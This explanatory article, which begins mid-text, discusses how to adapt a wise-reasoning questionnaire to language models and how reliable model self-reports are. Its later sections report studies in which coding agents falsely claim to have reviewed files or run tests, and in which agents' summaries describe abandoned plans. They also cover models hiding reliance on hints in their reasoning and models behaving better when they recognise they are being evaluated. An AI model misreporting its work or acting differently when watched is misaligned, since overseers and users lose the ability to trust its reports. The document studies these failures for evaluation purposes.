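As a check that does not depend on such habits, two trained raters scored the written answers without knowing the researchers' hypothesis. Higher self-ratings went with higher scores from the raters (*B* = .19, where *B* is the slope of the line relating the two). The reported test statistic implies a correlation of about .19, so the self-ratings and the raters' scores shared less than 4% of their variation. Self-ratings can therefore carry some information about reasoning on a described conflict,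 but they are a poor substitute for having someone read the answer.

*Wisdom and Social Class* (Grossmann and Brienza, 2019), a conference paper on research published in 2017, describes two studies that tested whether a conflict described to participants reveals the same group differences as one they remember. In the first study, 2,145 Americans took the SWIS about a recent conflict with a friend or at work. People with more education and income reported less wise reasoning, and states with a higher average social class had lower average scores (a correlation of −.39).

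In the second study, 199 adults in Michigan read three letters to the advice column "Dear Abby" about conflicts between siblings, friends and spouses. An interviewer asked them how each story developed, why, how it ended and what should be done, and trained coders scored the transcripts. People who had not attended college scored about 0.4 standard deviations higher than those who had, after adjustment for intelligence, gender and answer length.

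Both methods linked higher class to less wise reasoning. The agreement is encouraging, but the studies involved different people, so they can't show that someone who scores high on one method would score high on the other. The Michigan result is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.82. The largest difference was between people with no college and people with some college, and the better-educated groups did not differ significantly.

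The same Michigan adults discussed invented newspaper articles about conflicts between groups in an unfamiliar country. Education made no significant difference in those discussions. A tester who wants to stay close to the SWIS should therefore write dilemmas about friends, relatives and colleagues rather than international politics.

None of these studies compared how people reason about a remembered conflict with how people reason about a description of the same conflict. An experiment could do this by having one group recall real conflicts and write them up. Each person in a second group would read one of these accounts as a stranger's problem, and each person in a third would read one and imagine being the person in it. All three groups would then write down their current thoughts about the conflict, and raters would score only those thoughts. Because each conflict would appear in every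 group, differences in topic could not explain differences in score.

The raters would not need a new scoring scheme. In *Training for Wisdom* (Grossmann, Dorfman and colleagues, 2021), raters scored people's accounts of their own recent conflicts for humility, change, other people's perspectives, compromise and resolution, nearly the same list as in the Ukraine study. Most scores were near the bottom of a 5-point scale. People's scores before and after a month of keeping a diary correlated at .48.

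### Facet by facet

Some of the five facets carry over to a hypothetical dilemma better than others. The slopes in this table come from the Ukraine study and relate each self-rated facet to the raters' overall score. The last column gives the scores of one GPT-4 answer from a 2024 trial.

| Facet | What happens to it in someone else's conflict | Slope | GPT-4, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others' perspectives | Mostly kept, but the respondent has no side of their own to set aside | .18 | 0 |
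| Change | Kept; the respondent can predict several outcomes | .27 | 2 |
| Limits of knowledge | Altered; a short description obviously leaves things out | .11 (not significant) | 0 |
| Compromise and resolution | Kept as advice, but the compromise costs the respondent nothing | .29 | 2 for each part |
| Outsider's view | Mostly lost; the respondent is already an outsider | .05 (not significant) | not scored |

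The outsider's view is the facet most clearly lost. The raters in the Ukraine study did not score it, because the respondents weren't involved in the conflict and already saw it from outside. Asking an American reading about Crimea to imagine an uninvolved person's view adds very little. The results on Solomon's paradox are consistent with this, since taking a third-person perspective helped students with their own betrayal but not significantly with a friend's. A tester who uses someone else's problem should drop this facet and report the other four separately, without calling the result a SWIS score. Asking respondents to imagine that the problem happened to them partly restores the facet, because they again have an involved perspective to step back from.

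This facet is worth keeping where possible because, in the first social class study, it was more strongly related to a state's average class (−.52) than the other four facets were (−.27 to −.37).

The "limits of knowledge" facet changes less obviously. Dana knows a lot about her quarrel with Priya, so she can easily believe that she knows everything important. A stranger who reads three sentences about it can see immediately that Priya's reasons for arriving late are missing. The stranger has to read attentively to write "it would help to know why she was late", but needs less humility than Dana would. A description can make the facet harder by including plenty of detail that seems to settle the matter but comes from only one side. A wise respondent would notice that Priya's account is missing.

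### A respondent with no side in the quarrel

When Dana recalls the quarrel, her involvement can affect her score in two ways. It may have made her reason less wisely at the time, because she had paid the owner and was angry, and the SWIS ought to detect this. It may also lead her to describe her behavior too kindly now, a bias that event reconstruction ought to reduce. Giving her a quarrel between strangers removes both effects, so the result no longer shows whether she can see the other side when she has lost money herself.

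A model that reads about Dana and Priya has no money in the house, no friendship to lose and no past behavior to excuse, so it has no stake to trigger the self-serving bias that makes personal conflicts hard for people. It is in the position from which people reason best. A high score can show that the model gives wise advice about other people's conflicts, which is useful to know because many users ask chatbots for such advice. The model might still reason less well when a user insists that its earlier answer was wrong.

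Adding "Imagine this happened to you" doesn't fully solve this problem, because the model then has to write as somebody with a stake, and the result may describe an imagined human narrator rather than the model. A tester can at least measure the instruction's effect by writing 50 new conflicts and giving each to the model in both versions. A test of this size would have at least an 80% chance of detecting a gap half as large as the one in the first student experiment.

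If the model scored the same on both versions, that would suggest it answers as an uninvolved adviser whatever the prompt tells it to imagine. A gap like the human one would be harder to interpret, because the model might be reproducing the partisan way people write about their own quarrels, or the published finding itself. Whether or not there is a gap, the tester should keep the scores from the two versions separate.

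### GPT-4 and Claude Opus on advice-column letters

In 2024, Grossmann's team gave a test of this kind to two chatbots, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus, for a BBC series on AI and the human mind. Grossmann based the prompts on the "Dear Abby" letters, Robson reports in *Dear AI*. Three research assistants scored the answers on the facets of wise reasoning.

In one letter, a newly married woman complained that her husband wanted her to go to bed when he did. GPT-4 predicted that the outcome would depend on how well the couple communicated, and suggested an agreed bedtime, separate bedtimes or counseling. It scored 2 out of 3 each for change, compromise and resolution, but 0 for humility and 0 for considering different perspectives. GPT-4 told the husband that "his controlling behaviour is not healthy", although it had heard only from his wife, which helps to explain the zeros.

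Robson reports that this pattern was fairly typical of both models. Grossmann's impression was that they did better than people on a range of facets, but not on humility. By contrast, in the questionnaire study by Wodziński and colleagues, models rated their own humility well above how human experts rated theirs. The studies used different models and tasks, but together they are a good reason to have raters read what a model writes instead of relying on its self-ratings.

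The trial was small and informal. Grossmann called the analysis "quick and dirty", and Robson notes that firm conclusions would require more trials, with people and chatbots answering the same prompts. The article does not report how often the assistants agreed with one another. Both models are long out of date, so their scores are weak evidence of what a current model would do.

### Dilemmas that an AI agent could face

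*Imagining and building wise machines*, published in a journal in 2026, addresses some of these weaknesses. Samuel Johnson and colleagues, including Grossmann, argue that a scenario needs enough detail to match a real situation, because what counts as wise depends on the context. They would have raters judge the reasoning as well as the final recommendation, and would let other models do the scoring only if their scores agree.

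Johnson and colleagues also warn that published test material appears in models' training data. Their warning is about psychology experiments in general, but it also applies to the "Dear Abby" letters, which come from a popular newspaper column. A tester can keep the structure of a letter and change everything else. For example, the bedtime dispute could become a dispute between two flatmates, one of whom insists that they always cook and eat together.

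Their most distinctive suggestion is to include problems that AI agents might face themselves, such as whether to carry out a debatably unethical request. These are expected conflicts, and a model can answer them as itself. Although it has no truthful answer about how it reacted when its sister shouted at it, it can say what it would do if a customer told it to charge Priya without an explanation, which could really happen in some jobs.

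The model's answer is still only a prediction of how it would act. Peetz and Grossmann (2021), whom Johnson and colleagues cite, linked people's wise reasoning about the future to better feelings toward the other person after a relationship problem, but this doesn't show whether a model will act as it predicts. The prediction does have a great advantage over an invented memory, because a tester can later put the model in the situation and find out whether the prediction was right. Johnson and colleagues likewise regard such tests as a start and write that nothing can replace interaction with the real world.

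### Choosing and writing a substitute

The right substitute depends on what the tester wants to claim.

| Substitute | What a high score can support | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else's problem | The model reasons wisely about conflicts in which it has no part | People who answered the same descriptions |
| "Imagine this happened to you" | The model can write how a wise person would reason with something at stake | People who imagined the same events |
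| A conflict the model may face | The model predicts that it would reason wisely in that situation | The model's later behavior in such a situation |

For most testers, someone else's problem is the best choice. The model can answer without pretending, and researchers have studied people doing the same task. The letters in the Michigan study were 145 to 180 words long, which is a reasonable minimum for a new description. The description should give each person a believable reason for what they did and leave out at least one fact that would matter.

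The description should also state how close the two people are and whether one has power over the other. In the first social class study, 730 people answered questions about both, and those with higher status than the other person reported less wise reasoning, partly because they felt less close to that person. If one model gets a dispute between friends and another gets a dispute between a manager and a trainee, their scores may differ for that reason alone.

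Open questions work better than rating items. A respondent can easily guess the wise answer to an item like "How important is it for you to try to search for compromise?" The Michigan questions about what happens next, why, and what should be done mention none of the facets, so the model has to bring up compromise or missing information without a hint. The tester can add self-ratings afterwards, with the stem from the Ukraine study, as a separate measure of how well the model describes its own answer.

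Answer length also matters, because models can easily write more than people. In the Michigan study, each extra 100 words went with a score about 0.2 standard deviations higher. If the same held for models, an answer 300 words longer than a person's would score 0.6 standard deviations higher, which is more than the difference between people with and without college. Longer answers may show more wisdom, but they also give raters more chances to find a sentence that fits a facet. The simplest precaution is to set the same word limit for models and people and check that the models keep to it.

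## Giving the model a real episode to report on

A described dilemma doesn't require the model to invent a memory, but the model has no part in the conflict. The tester can instead ask about a disagreement the model took part in, either one staged earlier in the conversation or one from a stored record of its past work. The SWIS then needs little rewording, because "While this situation was unfolding, I did the following" refers to something that happened. Some researchers instead give the model an invented life story, but the score then describes the invented character.

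### A disagreement staged in the same conversation

Suppose the tester plays Dana and asks the model to write to Priya about the holiday house, which cost £840. Dana stayed seven nights and Priya five. The model's draft asks Priya for £350, her share by nights, but Dana wants £420, half the bill. The two friends agreed before the trip to split the cost equally, but Dana mentions this only if the model asks. The procedure has six steps:

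1. Write a brief for the person or second model who will play the user. It should state what the user wants and why, which fact they hold back, and how often they object. Three objections give the model time to change course. The hidden fact should support the user in half of the disputes and the model in the other half.
2. Save every message, and the model's reasoning text if it is available. Make sure the whole dispute is still in the context window when the questions begin, because some products replace older messages with a summary.
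3. Ask the event reconstruction questions. "Where were you at the time?" has no sensible answer here, but "At which message did the disagreement begin?" and "How did it end?" do.
4. Collect the 21 ratings. Only then ask which message supports each one, because searching for evidence first could change the ratings.
5. Give the transcript of the dispute to at least two trained raters, without the self-ratings or the model's name. They score the same 21 items from 1 to 5, with a "can't tell" option.
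6. Compare the two sets of ratings for each item and each dispute.

Raters can do this kind of scoring fairly consistently. In the Ukraine study, Brienza and colleagues had two raters score each facet from 0 to 2, and their agreement ranged from .71 to .79, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Those raters left out the outsider's view, but it can be scored in a staged dispute because the model has a position to step back from.

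Extra items would help detect habitual agreement. For one sample, Brienza and colleagues mixed in seven items that were plausible in a conflict but unrelated to wisdom. A tester could add items about things the model plainly did not do, such as suggesting that Dana phone Priya. A model that rates these above 1 is not reporting on the transcript. The yes-or-no questions in the humility test by Rudnev and colleagues also suit this procedure, because checking whether a model did something is easier than checking how much it did it.

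The number of disputes needed depends on how closely the tester expects self-ratings to follow the raters' scores. For an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .19, as in the Ukraine study, the tester needs about 215 disputes. For a correlation of about .39, 50 are enough. A model can produce 215 disputes in an afternoon, but the raters will need much longer to read them.

### Checking a rating against the transcript

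After a staged dispute, a researcher can check the text for each strategy the model reports using. Nobody recorded Dana's real quarrel with Priya, so a researcher who doubts Dana's ratings can at best ask Priya.

| SWIS item | What raters can look for |
|---|---|
| "Double-checked whether my opinion on the situation might be incorrect" | A question about missing facts, or a new calculation after an objection |
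| "Put myself in the other person's shoes" | An accurate account of why the user wants something else |
| "Looked for different solutions as the situation evolved" | A new proposal after an objection |
| "Tried my best to find a way to accommodate both of us" | An offer that gives each side part of what it wants |
| "Wondered what I would think if I was somebody else watching the situation" | Often nothing; perhaps a sentence in the reasoning text |

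Suppose the model defends £350 against Dana's first two objections, then gives in at the third and writes a letter asking for £420. It rates itself 5 on the first item in the table. When the tester asks for evidence, the model says that it asked Dana in its second reply what the friends had agreed. But that reply contains no question and only repeats the case for splitting the bill by nights. The raters find no check anywhere else in the replies or the reasoning text, so they score the item 1.

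This false rating would be hard to spot in the overall SWIS score. If the model's four ratings for limits of knowledge are 5, 4, 5 and 4, the facet average is 4.50. Replacing the false 5 with a 1 lowers that average to 3.50 and the overall score by just 0.20. A tester should publish the number of contradicted ratings alongside the score.

Items about private thoughts are harder to check, because a model's written reasoning is not a complete record of how it reached a reply. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, used a rule that would work here too. They marked a claim as unfaithful only if the records contradicted it or if it clearly went beyond what the records established, and left it unresolved if the records could not settle it. Under this rule, a rating of 5 for wondering how a stranger would see the dispute is usually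 unresolved, while the claim about asking Dana is false.

### A stored record of the model's past work

Staged disputes are artificial, but there are now detailed records of real disputes involving many models. Coding agents are models that edit files and run commands for a developer, and the software they run in logs each action. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) used a version of SWE-chat, a public collection of these logs, that contained 5,851 sessions and 355,942 actions.

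Some of these sessions contain real friction. Yang and colleagues studied cases in which a developer challenged an agent's claim about its work and the agent admitted the problem. Resolving the problem took a median of three further user messages, and 40% of user messages in these cases expressed dissatisfaction, compared with 18% in other sessions.

These cases would still make a poor sample for a wisdom test, because the agent conceded in all of them. The concessions helped Yang and colleagues confirm that something was wrong with the claim, but a sample of concessions leaves out sessions in which the agent stubbornly defended a mistake or was right not to concede. The tester should instead draw at random from all sessions in which a user objected.

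The dispute also needs to give the model a chance to show the facets that the SWIS measures. In one case, an agent added 4 to-do files to an existing 6 and reported that the total had risen from 6 to 14. When the user asked how, the agent recounted and corrected the total to 10. This exchange can show whether the agent double-checks its opinion, but it offers nothing to compromise on. A dispute over whether to rewrite a module or patch it would cover more of the scale.

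Once the tester has chosen an episode, they paste the full log into a fresh session and tell the model, truthfully, that it comes from its own earlier work. The session should use the same model version that produced the log, or the report will be about a predecessor. The remaining steps are the same as for a staged dispute. The tester asks what the model did in that session, not what it is likely to do next given its history.

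The tester should paste in the log itself, not the summary the agent wrote at the end. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that these summaries referred to only about one action in eleven, which is partly unavoidable because a typical session had 59 actions and a typical summary made four claims. Summaries matched the actions of agents that had followed their plans, but the further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its summary resembled the plan instead (a correlation of .55). If an agent planned to consult the user and then didn't, its summary might therefore include the consultation anyway. A model that rates itself from such a summary would repeat the error, and raters who saw only the summary would miss it.

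### How accurately models report what they did

A model can give an inaccurate report even when there is a record to check it against. In April 2025, the research group Transluce published an investigation of a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) cites it among the evidence that agents claim actions they never took. OpenAI attributed o3's false claims to a training process that rewarded attempts for looking successful. It reported reducing these claims by giving the model impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure.

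Smyth and colleagues then measured the problem in 12 newer models. Each model had to review a set of files, such as the code of a billing service, and report how it had done the review. All the files fit within the model's context window. The researchers counted a file as read if even one line unique to that file had reached the model.

In 774 of 1,140 runs (68%), the agent left at least one file unread. It claimed a complete review in 53% of these incomplete runs, didn't mention the gap in 27%, and admitted it in 20%. More capable models in the same family were no more honest about incomplete reviews. The three GPT-5.6 models, which OpenAI released after its work on o3, falsely claimed a complete review in 48% of their incomplete runs.

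The agents already had the evidence that would have corrected these reports in their context windows, so lack of access does not explain the errors. The rates are probably higher than in ordinary work, because Smyth and colleagues designed large, scattered sets of files after simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior.

Reports from real work look better but still far from reliable. Yang and colleagues checked 435 reports from SWE-chat and found at least one unfaithful claim in 37% of them, though most individual claims were accurate. The accuracy figures for their automated detector imply that about 484 of the 2,356 claims in its test, or 21%, were unfaithful.

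The kind of error matters too, because the SWIS asks what the respondent did, not how well it worked. Of 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them, 69% overstated the success of the work, for example by calling an unfinished task "Done". Only 4% misreported which actions the agent had taken. Models may describe their actions better than their results, or developers may notice broken software more readily than a false account of how the agent worked on it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe one such false account, in which an agent reported that all tests passed although it had only searched the test files and never run them.

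Training a model to admit its failures can also produce false admissions. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training models to report when they break instructions or take shortcuts. According to figures in *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a version of GPT-5 trained this way admitted about 93% of its made-up statements across five tests, but it also confessed in about 21% of the cases where it had made nothing up. On the SWIS, such a model could rate itself too low, so raters should look for undeserved 1s as well as undeserved 5s.

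None of these studies asked a model 21 specific questions about a dispute. Direct questions might produce more accurate answers than a free report, since many of the agents Yang and colleagues studied corrected themselves once a user pointed to the problem. Nobody has tested this for wise reasoning.

Another model can do the checking, but its results depend heavily on its instructions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a model judge whether session logs supported 99 claims that simple matching rules could not settle. The model accepted 67% of them, while a human coder accepted 36%. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that caught 87% of unfaithful claims, because they had told it which kinds of error to look for. When they simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60%. A tester who uses a model as a rater should therefore give it the table of evidence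 for each item and compare a sample of its scores with human ones.

### Assigned life stories

A researcher can also give the model somebody else's past, most simply through a short description in the prompt. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026) used a description built from a survey participant's age, religion, income and similar details, with the instruction "Do not hedge or speak in generalities". A model that follows this instruction can hardly reply that it is an AI with no conflicts to recall, so it has to invent a conflict that suits the description.

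*MemoryForge* (Tang and Guo, 2026) supplies the memories as well. The system starts from a brief description, such as a 35-year-old scientist in New York. A model first works out a background for this person, including family, acquaintances and the real events of each year. It then chooses milestones that would lead to the person described and divides the life into periods. Finally, it writes memories at three levels of detail: summaries of whole periods, accounts of recurring events, and individual scenes. In the scenes, models play the characters turn by turn, and the system records the main character's private thoughts along with their words and actions. During a later conversation, the system retrieves the memories most relevant to the situation.

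The detailed scenes come from the last five years of the character's life, which suits a test about the past few months. On a benchmark of how convincingly a model plays a character, this method averaged 4.61 out of 5 with GPT-5.4-Mini, compared with 4.35 for the best of five methods that used other character descriptions or training. With a Gemini model, the gap was only 0.10. The benchmark doesn't measure how accurately the character recalls a scene.

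An earlier paper, *Generative Agents* (2023), let characters live in a simulated town for two days of game time, then interviewed them about their past experiences and plans. One hundred people compared the answers from different versions of the system.

A SWIS score from an assigned life describes the character because the character's conduct was settled before the test began. If the nurse from Leeds shouts at her ward manager in the record, an accurate rating for perspective-taking may be low, however patiently the model treats its users. Giving the same model a calmer nurse's memories should raise the score. A tester can still check the ratings against the scene, including the rating for taking an outsider's view, because the record includes private thoughts. But this only tests how faithfully the model uses the record, not how wisely it reasons.

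Sometimes a researcher wants to study the character itself. A psychologist might try out a new version of the SWIS on simulated people to find confusing questions before paying real participants. Other researchers want to predict how particular people would answer. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, interviewed real people, gave the transcripts to models, and compared the models' survey answers with the participants' own. The participants also took the survey again two weeks later.

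*Identity from the Outside* (2026) reports that the simulations of 1,052 people reached 85% of the accuracy with which those people reproduced their own answers, compared with about 70% for simulations that had only demographic details. The 85% is relative to each person's own consistency. If Dana gave the same answer to 80% of the questions two weeks later, her simulation would need to match 68% of her answers to reach 85%.

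That accuracy may not carry over to the SWIS, because the SWIS is about one particular quarrel and a general survey isn't. If Dana's interview covered the holiday bill, a researcher can compare her simulation's ratings of that quarrel with her own. Otherwise, the simulation has to invent a conflict, and even Dana's own scores for two different conflicts might agree only weakly. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) notes that simulated answers can vary less than human ones, so researchers who want to describe a population should also check the spread of scores.

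### Memory, stakes and test recognition

In the SWIS, memory serves to tie the ratings to a real event, and a transcript does that better because it keeps every word. A model given a transcript or log is reading about the episode rather than remembering it, but if Dana reread her messages to Priya before answering, her ratings would still be about her own conduct, and probably more accurate.

The objection does hold for anything that was never written down. Dana may remember a doubt she kept to herself, while a model has only the log. Its ratings might then show only that it is good at judging transcripts. To find out, the tester can give the same transcript to the same model in two fresh sessions, labeled once as its own work and once as another assistant's. If the ratings match, the model is judging its own conduct by the same standard as anyone else's. If the ratings are higher when the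 work is labeled as its own, the model is biased in its own favor. Reading a record can therefore replace recall for questions about what the model did, but it can't show that the model has any private knowledge of its past.

A second worry is that the model has nothing at stake in a staged dispute. Dana stood to lose £70 and perhaps a friend, but a brief can't give a model money or a friend to lose. The tester can at least choose disputes in which the wise reply conflicts with what training may have rewarded. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward models for appearing to have finished a task. If so, a dispute in which the model can concede only by admitting that its work is incomplete puts more pressure on it than a debate about etiquette. Logged disputes also have real consequences, though mostly for the user. People in laboratory role-plays also have little at stake, unlike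 people who recall a real quarrel.

Finally, the model may recognize that it is being tested. *The Personality Trap* (2026) describes earlier work in which models from several families gave more socially desirable answers to personality questionnaires once they could infer that they were being evaluated. Some human respondents also make themselves look good when they know they are taking a test. With a model, comparing its ratings with the transcript exposes much of this.

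A staged dispute doesn't show how a model usually behaves if the model recognized the test and behaved unusually well. Conflicts that people recall don't have this problem, because they happened before anyone asked about them. The same is true of logged disputes from the model's ordinary work. A tester can match staged and logged disputes by topic and have the same raters score both. If the model reasons clearly better in the staged disputes, those scores are a poor guide to how it treats real users.

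## How invented memories compare with other unreliable self-reports

A model answering a wisdom test can make several kinds of claim about itself. Suppose it writes: "Last month a user and I disagreed about a letter. I gave way because he pointed out a fact I had missed. I usually try to see both sides. Even now I notice some doubt about whether I was fair." These four sentences describe a past event, the reason for a decision, a general disposition and a present inner state. Any of them could be false, but each has to be checked in a different way.

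| Kind of claim | What would make it true | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| A past event | The event happened and the model took part in it | Look for a record; reject events that would require a human life |
| How it reached an answer | The factors it names really affected the answer | Change one factor and run the question again |
| A general disposition | The model behaves that way across many situations | Measure its behavior in those situations |
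| A present inner state | The model is in that state | Create or change the state, then see whether the report follows |

An invented quarrel with a sister fails the first check immediately. The other three kinds of claim are harder to check, and the results are more mixed.

### Explaining an answer

People often give plausible but wrong reasons for what they do. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson gathered the classic evidence in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one study, shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people in such situations infer a likely cause from general ideas about why anyone would make that choice, rather than observing the actual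 cause.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) looked for similar omissions in the written reasoning of 12 models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without hints and then with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. Whenever a model switched to the hinted answer, another model judged whether its reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint.

Across 10,276 switches, the reasoning acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models were not clearly better. It also varied with the hint, and was 79.4% for a stolen answer key and 53.9% for a professor's opinion.

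The rate was lowest, at 35.5%, when the prompt told the model that it had chosen the hinted answer in an earlier conversation. No such conversation had taken place, so the experimenter had in effect given the model an invented memory. This hint caused only 650 of the switches, but in most of them the reasoning did not mention its influence. A tester therefore can't rely on a model's reasoning to show that a false premise about its past affected its SWIS ratings.

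These percentages depend on what counts as an acknowledgment. Young's second method accepted any reasoning that mentioned the hint, which raised the figure for the professor's opinion from 53.9% to 97.3%. Many models evidently noted what the professor thought, then presented their conclusion as their own. Each model answered each version only once, so some switches may have had nothing to do with the hint.

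In a rough keyword count, acknowledgments of the hints appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suspects that models suppress the information. Part of the gap may simply be due to the prompt, which asked for a single choice and gave the model no reason to discuss hints in its answer. In either case, testers should save the reasoning text where they can.

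An explanation that leaves something out can still be useful. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's explanations help others predict what it will do next. They gave 18 models 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differed in one or two details. Five other models then predicted the answer to the second case from the answer to the first, with and without the explanation.

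The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. If predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 78% with it, the gain is:

(0.78 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) ≈ 0.27

Gains ranged from 11% to 37% across the 18 models. A model's own explanations also helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger.

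However, in roughly 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading the explanation. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between a car continuing into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue and explained that it avoided intervening when the numbers were equal. When the men and women changed places, it swerved into the men, though anyone who believed its explanation would have predicted that it would let the car continue.

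The best check is to change the supposed cause and rerun the question, as Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) did in *Would this change your answer?* The model Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code, giving the function's range as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11 in 26 of 30 answers. Two of the code's inputs were named "max" and "min", although they did not work as a maximum and a minimum. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 answers, so they could identify the cause without asking the model for its reasons.

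A tester can do the same with the SWIS. Suppose a model's explanation for rating perspective-taking 5 is that the narrator asked her sister for her reasons. The tester can delete the sentence about asking the sister and have the model rate the story again in several new sessions. If the rating stays at 5, either the explanation was wrong or the rest of the story was enough to justify the rating.

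### Describing a general disposition

The claim "I usually try to see both sides" covers many situations, so one example can neither prove nor refute it. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) compared such claims with measured behavior on nine tests, on topics such as demographic bias, lying under pressure and breaking rules while using tools. One test measured how often a model abandons a correct answer in each academic subject when a user objects. The study had 12 entries from nine models because three were tested both with and without reasoning.

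For each test, the researchers asked the model to predict its own rates in each situation. They compared its predictions with those from other sources, some of which had the same information.

| Basis of the prediction | Mean correlation with behavior | Median, adjusted for noise |
|---|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description | .04 | .00 |
| The model on itself, from its record in other situations | .19 | .23 |
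| An outside analyst, from the same record | .28 | .34 |
| The model on itself, from the exact test questions | .24 | .27 |
| The model on AI agents in general, from the same questions | .28 | .36 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, from the same questions | .35 | .47 |
| Other models' measured behavior | .53 | .69 |

The last column gives the median correlation after each correlation is divided by the highest value that a perfect predictor could reach given the noise in the measurements. Because the .00 is a median, some models' self-reports could still have been useful. The mean is slightly higher, at .04.

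Both columns measure whether a model can predict in which situations it behaves worse, not whether it can predict its overall rate. A model that gives the same prediction for every situation scores zero, however close that prediction is to its average. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, predicted that it would give in to a user 0% of the time in every subject. Some of the poor results therefore come from blanket denials rather than from ranking the situations wrongly.

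The outside analyst was Claude Sonnet 4, and the researchers told it which model it was judging. Its predictions were modestly better than the models' own, and the difference was unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval .02 to .19). The useful information was evidently in the record, and having produced the record gave a model no advantage in reading it.

The models seem to have answered from a general idea of how AI assistants behave, much as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers answered from a general idea of why people like stockings. When the models had the exact test questions, their predictions correlated with their own behavior at .27 and with other models' behavior at .25. (The .27 differs slightly from the .24 in the table because it comes from a separate comparison.) The one clear effect of asking about "you" was on the six tests where a high rate is harmful. Given only a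 description, models predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

The study doesn't rule out all self-knowledge. After Blandfort and Pawar accounted for other models' behavior, predictions from the exact questions still correlated slightly (.12) with what the model did. That could reflect self-knowledge or careful reading of the questions. Some tests also left little for a model to know about itself in particular, since models mostly find the same academic subjects difficult. But the models differed a great deal on the tests of rule-breaking with tools, and their self-reports were no better there.

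Contreras addressed a different question, whether models that claim more of a quality actually show more of it, and found a weak link between self-reports and human ratings. Self-reports are therefore a poor way to rank either models or the situations that one model faces. A tester who wants to know whether a model sees both sides should put it in some disagreements and count how often it does.

### Profiles that come from the questionnaire

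A questionnaire can produce a personality profile even when a model's answers depend little on the questions. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, separated a model's apparent trait from its habit of choosing one end of the scale, which requires items scored in opposite directions. For neuroticism, agreeing with "I worry about things" raises the score and agreeing with "I keep my cool" lowers it.

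If *F* is the average rating on the first kind of item, *R* is the average on the second, and the scale runs from 1 to 5, then:

trait = 3 + (*F* − *R*) / 2

response bias = (*F* + *R*) / 2 − 3

Someone who ticks 4 for worrying and 2 for keeping cool has a trait score of 4 and no bias. A model that ticks 4 for both has a trait score of 3, the midpoint, and a bias of 1.

Meyer and colleagues gave 56 models a 300-item personality questionnaire and compared them with 20,993 people. Response bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the differences between models, but only 9% to 16% of the differences between people. Five models gave the same number for all 300 items. The ten proprietary models, generally the most capable, showed less bias than the others. They still showed more than people did once the researchers allowed for noise in individual people's answers.

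These percentages describe differences between models. If training has made most models similar in some trait, even a moderate habit of agreeing will explain most of the remaining differences. A table ranking models by questionnaire scores may therefore mostly rank them by how they use the scale, but the result doesn't prove that no model has stable traits.

The SWIS has no reversed items, so these formulas can't separate its scores from a habit of agreeing. A tester could add a few, such as "Stuck to my first opinion throughout", and leave them out of the score. Models may react to the negative wording, as people did. But if a model ticks 4 for both "Double-checked whether my opinion on the situation might be incorrect" and "Stuck to my first opinion throughout", there is little reason to trust its ratings.

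### Reporting a present inner state

Claims about inner states are the hardest to check, because usually nobody knows what state the model is in. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) got around this by creating the state. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, tested the company's Claude models. A model processes text by computing large sets of numbers called activations. Lindsey recorded the activations for a prompt such as "Tell me about dust", subtracted the average for other words, and added the difference to the model's activations in an unrelated conversation. The prompt in that conversation explained that researchers could inject thoughts this way and asked whether the model detected one.

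At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the right concept about 20% of the time. It had to report the injection before mentioning the concept, so it could not have worked out the answer by reading its own text. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. Injecting the same concepts during unrelated yes-or-no questions did not make it say yes more often.

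This is good evidence that some of the model's reports depend on its internal state. But the model failed in most trials, and Lindsey warns that it may make up the details around a correct answer. In one trial, Opus 4.1 correctly reported a thought about constellations, then added that Orion and the Big Dipper had appeared "vividly", though the experiment can't confirm the vividness.

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to memory. Lindsey inserted the irrelevant word "bread" into the text as if Opus 4.1 had written it, then asked the model whether it had meant to. The model normally replied that the word was an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations from before that word, it accepted the word as intentional. The model therefore seems to draw on its earlier internal activity as well as the visible text, and an experimenter can give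 it a false memory of an intention by altering that activity.

After a staged dispute over Dana's holiday bill, a model might have information about its earlier replies that the transcript doesn't show. That wouldn't help it report on an invented quarrel, because there was no earlier activity to draw on.

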